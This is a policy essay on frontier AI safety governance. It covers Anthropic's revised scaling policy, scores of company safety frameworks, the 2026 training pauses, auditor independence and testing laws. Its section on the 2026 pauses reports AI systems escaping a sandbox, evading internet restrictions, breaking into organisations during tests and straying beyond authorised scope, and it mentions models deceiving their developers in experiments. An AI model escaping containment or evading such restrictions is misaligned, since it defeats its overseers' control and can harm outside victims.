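The promise always had an exception. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, that the first version let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless rival. The second version widened the exception, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent protection. Many people nevertheless thought the promise was binding, and Williams and Freund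 say Anthropic failed to correct them.

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It keeps the safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. But protecting model weights from theft by governments, previously a commitment for more capable models, is now only a recommendation. Anthropic also promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and a "roadmap" of safety goals that it describes as non-binding.

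Anthropic gave three reasons for the change:

- Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. In biology, for example, it could show neither that the risk was low nor that it was high.
- The political climate had turned against regulation, so governments were not going to make other companies adopt the same safeguards.
- One company might find the strongest safeguards impossible to build alone. RAND had judged that the highest level of security for model weights was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

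Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider, quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

Karnofsky adds a reason against self-regulation in general, which is that it can put a company under pressure to reach favorable findings about its own models and safeguards. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable probability that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the required safeguards ready by then without pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing it about as much. Declaring that a model had crossed one of these thresholds could therefore have been extremely damaging to the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any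 unreasonable decisions as a result, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

Karnofsky was defending the new policy, so he had a reason to stress the faults of the old one, but his account is valuable because he saw the process from inside. The pressure he describes arises when a company judges its own model and a bad verdict would have serious consequences for the company. Anthropic reduced the pressure by making those consequences less severe. A legislature could instead give the judgement to someone outside the company.

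He also argues that a pause by Anthropic alone would probably have achieved little, because some close rivals would have treated it as an opportunity and, while the evidence remained ambiguous, the public would mostly have seen it as a false alarm. Williams and Freund largely accept this. They think it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep a promise the company wouldn't follow. But they expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and they fear that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own promises. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz treats the change as a question of trust, because Anthropic had abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead if it would be dangerous.

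A less noticed change in version 3.0 concerns the ability to do AI research, which is the ability most closely tied to fears of extinction. The old policy had a threshold for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and Anthropic had promised to argue in writing that it had reduced the resulting risks to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 removed this threshold and kept only the higher one, a doubling of the pace of AI progress. If a model reaches that threshold, Anthropic commits to pursuing the relevant goals in its own roadmap. In autumn 2026 there was a dispute over whether the company had already crossed the higher threshold, but under version 3.0 the consequences of crossing it are mild.

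Whether or not Anthropic was right to change the policy, its promise to pause lasted about two and a half years, and the company withdrew it when keeping it looked likely to become expensive. Karnofsky imagines a regulator concluding from the new policy that "We can't leave this up to the companies", and he agrees with that conclusion.

### Should old thresholds still count?

Some people who want a pause argue that companies should honour "retroactive" commitments. These are the promises a careful person would have made in 2020 about what to do if a model appeared to deceive people or only pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since done these things in experiments, or come close. Those who want a pause conclude that developers should stop until safety researchers agree on the necessary safeguards and the companies have put them in place. They think people should act when a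 system looks potentially dangerous, even if it's unclear whether it has crossed the line.

The argument is right about a weakness of voluntary thresholds. An ability that sounded alarming in advance may seem ordinary by the time a model has it, and a company can then loosen its threshold. But nobody made these promises to stop in 2020, so anyone can imagine ones that support the policy they want now. Some would also have been mistakes. For instance, a promise to stop once a model outscored experts on biology questions would have relied on a poor measure of real danger.

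A more workable version would use thresholds that companies did publish. A company that replaced one would have to report for a set period, perhaps two years, whether its models had crossed the old threshold and what the old policy would have required. Anthropic's abandoned threshold for entry-level research would be a good place to start. The reporting would take little work, and outsiders could better judge whether the company had changed the threshold because it had learned something or because keeping it was inconvenient.

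### What the safety frameworks promise

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counted twelve companies that had published a safety framework by December 2025. At least four of the sixteen companies that promised one at Seoul had therefore apparently not published one.

The researchers, from the organisation SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They also calculated the score of an imaginary company that copied the best practice of any of the twelve on every criterion:

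| Part of the framework | Median company | Imaginary company with every best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance, such as audits and who decides | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when describing major decisions, including whether to pause development. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors. Some promises had weakened over time without a clear explanation.

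The scores measure what the companies' documents promise, so Anthropic's 34% doesn't mean that it has dealt with 34% of the risk. A company may do more or less than it promises. The criteria come from industries with decades of practice, and SaferAI's staff had to use their judgement in applying them. Anthropic's score also predates version 3.0. Stelling and colleagues found the wording so vague that outsiders can't easily predict what a company will do, or tell afterwards whether it kept its promise. That finding matters most to a legislator, and it depends much less on the exact scores.

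Companies can write promises that people can check. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of developing, by 1 January 2027, a way to find jailbreaks at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays people to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met the goal in October, after comparing its automated system with bounties it ran between April and September.

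But Anthropic chose the goal, made the comparison and marked the goal complete. Version 3.0 requires independent review of an Anthropic risk report only if the report covers an extremely capable model and Anthropic considers the published version "significantly redacted". Williams and Freund conclude that, for other reports, Anthropic will effectively be assessing itself.

### Did the pauses of 2026 follow a threshold?

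In February 2026 Karnofsky wrote that he didn't believe any leading company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like Anthropic's. Before the end of the year, OpenAI and Anthropic had both held back models or training several times.

OpenAI paused some of its training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it (Heath, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026). Axios reported that the pause lasted two weeks. In September the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, and later said that doing so had put it at a real competitive disadvantage (Free Press Journal, *ChatGPT Turns 4*, 2026). The Press Trust of India linked that pause to an agent that got around restrictions on its internet access. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported the same month that OpenAI had shelved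 the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

Anthropic announced on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. On 30 November it paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the early training of its next model from November to January. Amodei said the training delay was proactive and not a response to a safety or security problem, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

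| Date in 2026 | What the company held back | What apparently led to it |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic: general release of Claude Mythos Preview | The model's hacking ability |
| Early August | OpenAI: internal work on GPT-6 Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules | Doubt about whether Astra was below OpenAI's "Critical" threshold |
| August | OpenAI: some training, for two weeks | An escape from a sandbox |
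| August | Anthropic: outside cyber evaluations and some riskier training | Its models had broken into three organisations during tests |
| September | OpenAI: training and evaluation of its most capable models | An agent evaded internet restrictions |
| September | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal test results |
| November | Anthropic: release of new advanced models and training of the next one | The company's judgement that its safeguards needed to improve |

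Only OpenAI's decision in early August clearly followed a threshold the company had published. Three of the other decisions came after incidents. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, its policy may not have had a hacking threshold, because version 3.0 had removed all references to cyber operations six weeks earlier. Karnofsky's prediction therefore mostly held. Companies did slow down, but seldom because a written policy required them to.

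The companies deserve some credit for this because they went beyond what their policies required, but it is poor evidence that thresholds work without a law behind them. Pausing after an embarrassing breach may be sensible, but the public learned about the Hugging Face breach partly because it had an outside victim. If agents escape inside a company's own network and harm nobody else, the company faces much less pressure to stop.

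The companies also decided for themselves when to resume. Anthropic says it will extend the latest delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on security by January, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). It has moved dozens of engineers from improving the models' abilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees are following. It has also continued smaller research projects, which will make up for part of the delay. Six weeks is long for this industry but short compared with the years Karnofsky thought the strongest safeguards might take.

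Anthropic had gone public only eleven days before it announced the delay, and investors could have responded by selling their shares. Instead, the share price rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). That is mildly encouraging, although a share price can rise for many reasons, and shareholders may react differently to a two-year pause.

Both companies now want rules that also bind their rivals. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with other developers, but Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, notes that the developers might find it hard to agree. In an essay of 30 November, OpenAI complains that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. It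 proposes a series of capability thresholds, with every developer required to show, by the same standards, that its safeguards are sufficient before it passes each one.

Amodei asks for a federal law covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside companies, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and control over the general pace of progress. UA.News reports that a regulator could block the release of a model that proved too dangerous, and that he considers voluntary measures insufficient.

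Large companies can benefit from rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow, so legislators should examine these proposals with some suspicion. But anyone who thinks voluntary testing makes a law unnecessary has to explain why the head of the company with the highest-scoring framework disagrees.

### Who should run the tests?

A law that requires testing doesn't have to leave it to the developer or hand it to the government. There are at least five candidates, and the best-informed of them is also the least independent:

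| Who runs the tests | Access | Independence | Capacity | Power to act on a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Complete | None | The largest staff and the most computing power | Can stop the model, or choose not to |
| An outside evaluator that the developer pays | Whatever the contract allows | Weak, because the developer can hire somebody else next time | Small specialist teams | Can warn the public if the contract allows it |
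| Embedded evaluators, such as METR | Close to an employee's | Better, but they need the company's invitation | A few people at a time | Can publish findings, subject to redaction |
| Verifiers licensed by the government | A legal right, if the law grants it | Depends on who chooses and pays them | Would have to grow quickly | Can give an opinion that a regulator may act on |
| A state body, such as Britain's AI Security Institute | By agreement now, or by right under a law | Independent of the companies, but open to political pressure | Can see state secrets, but depends on its budget | Can order changes or block a release if the law allows it |

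Embedded evaluators, the newest of these, work inside a company with access similar to an employee's, so they can examine records and unreleased models that an ordinary outside tester never sees. Amodei committed Anthropic to using them in September and says the work has begun. A company may still limit what they publish, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's report on its research.

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Amodei says it also advocates steps similar to embedded evaluators. The accord covers more of the industry than Anthropic's promise did, but like that promise, it can't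 be enforced in court, and a company that withdraws will suffer only embarrassment.

A company that chooses its own auditor can choose a lenient one. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of five auditors would independently approve an unsafe model 20% of the time. If the company can try all five in private and publish only the most favourable report, its chance of approval rises from 20% to 67%.

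*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes several ways to keep auditors independent of the companies they examine. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties and use standard contracts that prevent companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. People who moved between an auditor and a developer would have to wait before working on the other side. The paper also proposes new ways of paying auditors to make them less dependent on those companies. Finally, it suggests that an "auditor of auditors" could set standards and withdraw accreditation, much as an American board oversees the accountants who audit public companies.

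Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. At the second, they see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the whole organisation. At the fourth, they could rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for advanced AI generally and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They think the third and fourth aren't feasible yet.

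A law that demanded proof against deception today would require something no auditor can provide. It could still require the second level from the largest developers and fund research into the higher levels. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate models, including METR and Apollo Research, and could gain work from such a law. That is a reason to check how much an audit would really cost, although the proposal also includes rules that would make auditors' jobs harder.

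Brundage and colleagues also want an audit's conclusions to expire when the facts behind them change. A developer may alter the model, the software around it or its safeguards within days, so an accurate certificate can soon become misleading. This is a reason not to rely on a single test before release, whoever performs it.

Representative Josh Gottheimer, who wants the National Security Agency to review models before release, argues that outside organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. His argument is persuasive for weapons, because a tester may need to know state secrets to judge whether a model's advice would help with a nuclear or biological weapon. It is much less persuasive for loss of control, because METR, an outside organisation, has relevant testing experience and the evidence is mostly in the companies' records.

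More money can also increase capacity. Britain's institute built the Zero Energy network and tested models on it within the government. The American testing centre works with developers under voluntary agreements, so it can't insist on seeing a model. A compulsory review would solve that problem but need more staff.

Senator Maria Cantwell's framework, published on 7 October 2026, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology set safety standards, the government and outside organisations test models continuously, and independent auditors check whether developers complied. A committee aide from her party told Roll Call (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026) that weapons tests might need national security expertise, while outside testers might be better at studying whether agents deceive their operators or escape from test environments.

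This division fits the evidence better than giving everything to one body. But the framework contains no legislative text, and the aide said Cantwell would settle enforcement in later negotiations. Without enforcement, a regulator could learn that a model was dangerous and be unable to stop its release. Cantwell is the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee and may become its chair in January, so the framework has a better chance of becoming a bill than it did when she published it.

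The developer would still do most of the testing under any of these arrangements, because nobody else can test every version of every model. Outsiders would choose some of the tests, repeat a sample of the developer's own, and report to someone with the power to act. If they found the developer's results reliable, they could check fewer of them.

### Turning a company's promises into law

California's SB 53 falls between voluntary promises and thresholds set by a legislature. It keeps some of the advantages of voluntary testing, because a company can use its own knowledge and update its methods, but it penalises a company that breaks its own published framework.

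Holding companies to their own safety promises works only if the promises are clear enough to show when a company has broken them. Suppose two companies' models each succeed at a dangerous task in 5 of 20 runs. One company had promised to delay release after 2 successes, while the other had promised to "consider appropriate measures" if it found a severe risk. If both release their models, a court could penalise the first company, even though it had the better policy, while the second could say that it had considered appropriate measures. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation under SB 53.

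Larger fines would encourage companies to write vaguer policies unless the law also set a standard for the wording. With fines as small as California's, a large company has little financial reason to care how precise its policy is. If the fine were $1 billion, its lawyers would probably remove the policy's numerical commitments.

Companies can also keep their ambitious promises out of the legally enforceable document. Anthropic meets its legal duties partly through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, so its voluntary policy and its statutory one need not contain the same commitments. Having two documents may be useful, since a company might avoid setting difficult goals if they were legally binding. But the regulator needs the thresholds that the company will actually use to decide whether to release a model.

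A law could reduce companies' incentive to write vague frameworks by specifying what a framework must contain. For each dangerous ability, it would have to name the test, the number of runs, the result that counts as crossing the threshold, and what the company will do if that happens. Companies could still choose their own figures, and a regulator could compare them across companies. To weaken a threshold, a company would have to give its reasons beforehand, and the old threshold would remain in force until an independent reviewer had examined them.

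The law could also base its minimum standard on what companies already do. According to Stelling and colleagues, a company that adopted every best practice in use among the twelve would score 54%, three times the median. Karnofsky has found that policymakers are much more willing to require practices that developers already follow than untried ones. A company might hesitate to introduce a new safeguard if it expected the law to make that safeguard permanent, though it might also welcome a rule that made its rivals bear the same cost.

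A standard based on existing practice can't require a safeguard that no company has built. For example, no company can yet protect a model's weights from the most capable governments, and RAND thinks companies will probably need the state's help to do so. No company has built reliable protection against loss of control either. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks describe research the company hopes to do on this problem, with few measures that it could put in place today. A law that enforced those frameworks would let companies continue while the research was unfinished, unless legislators themselves decided when a missing safeguard should stop development.
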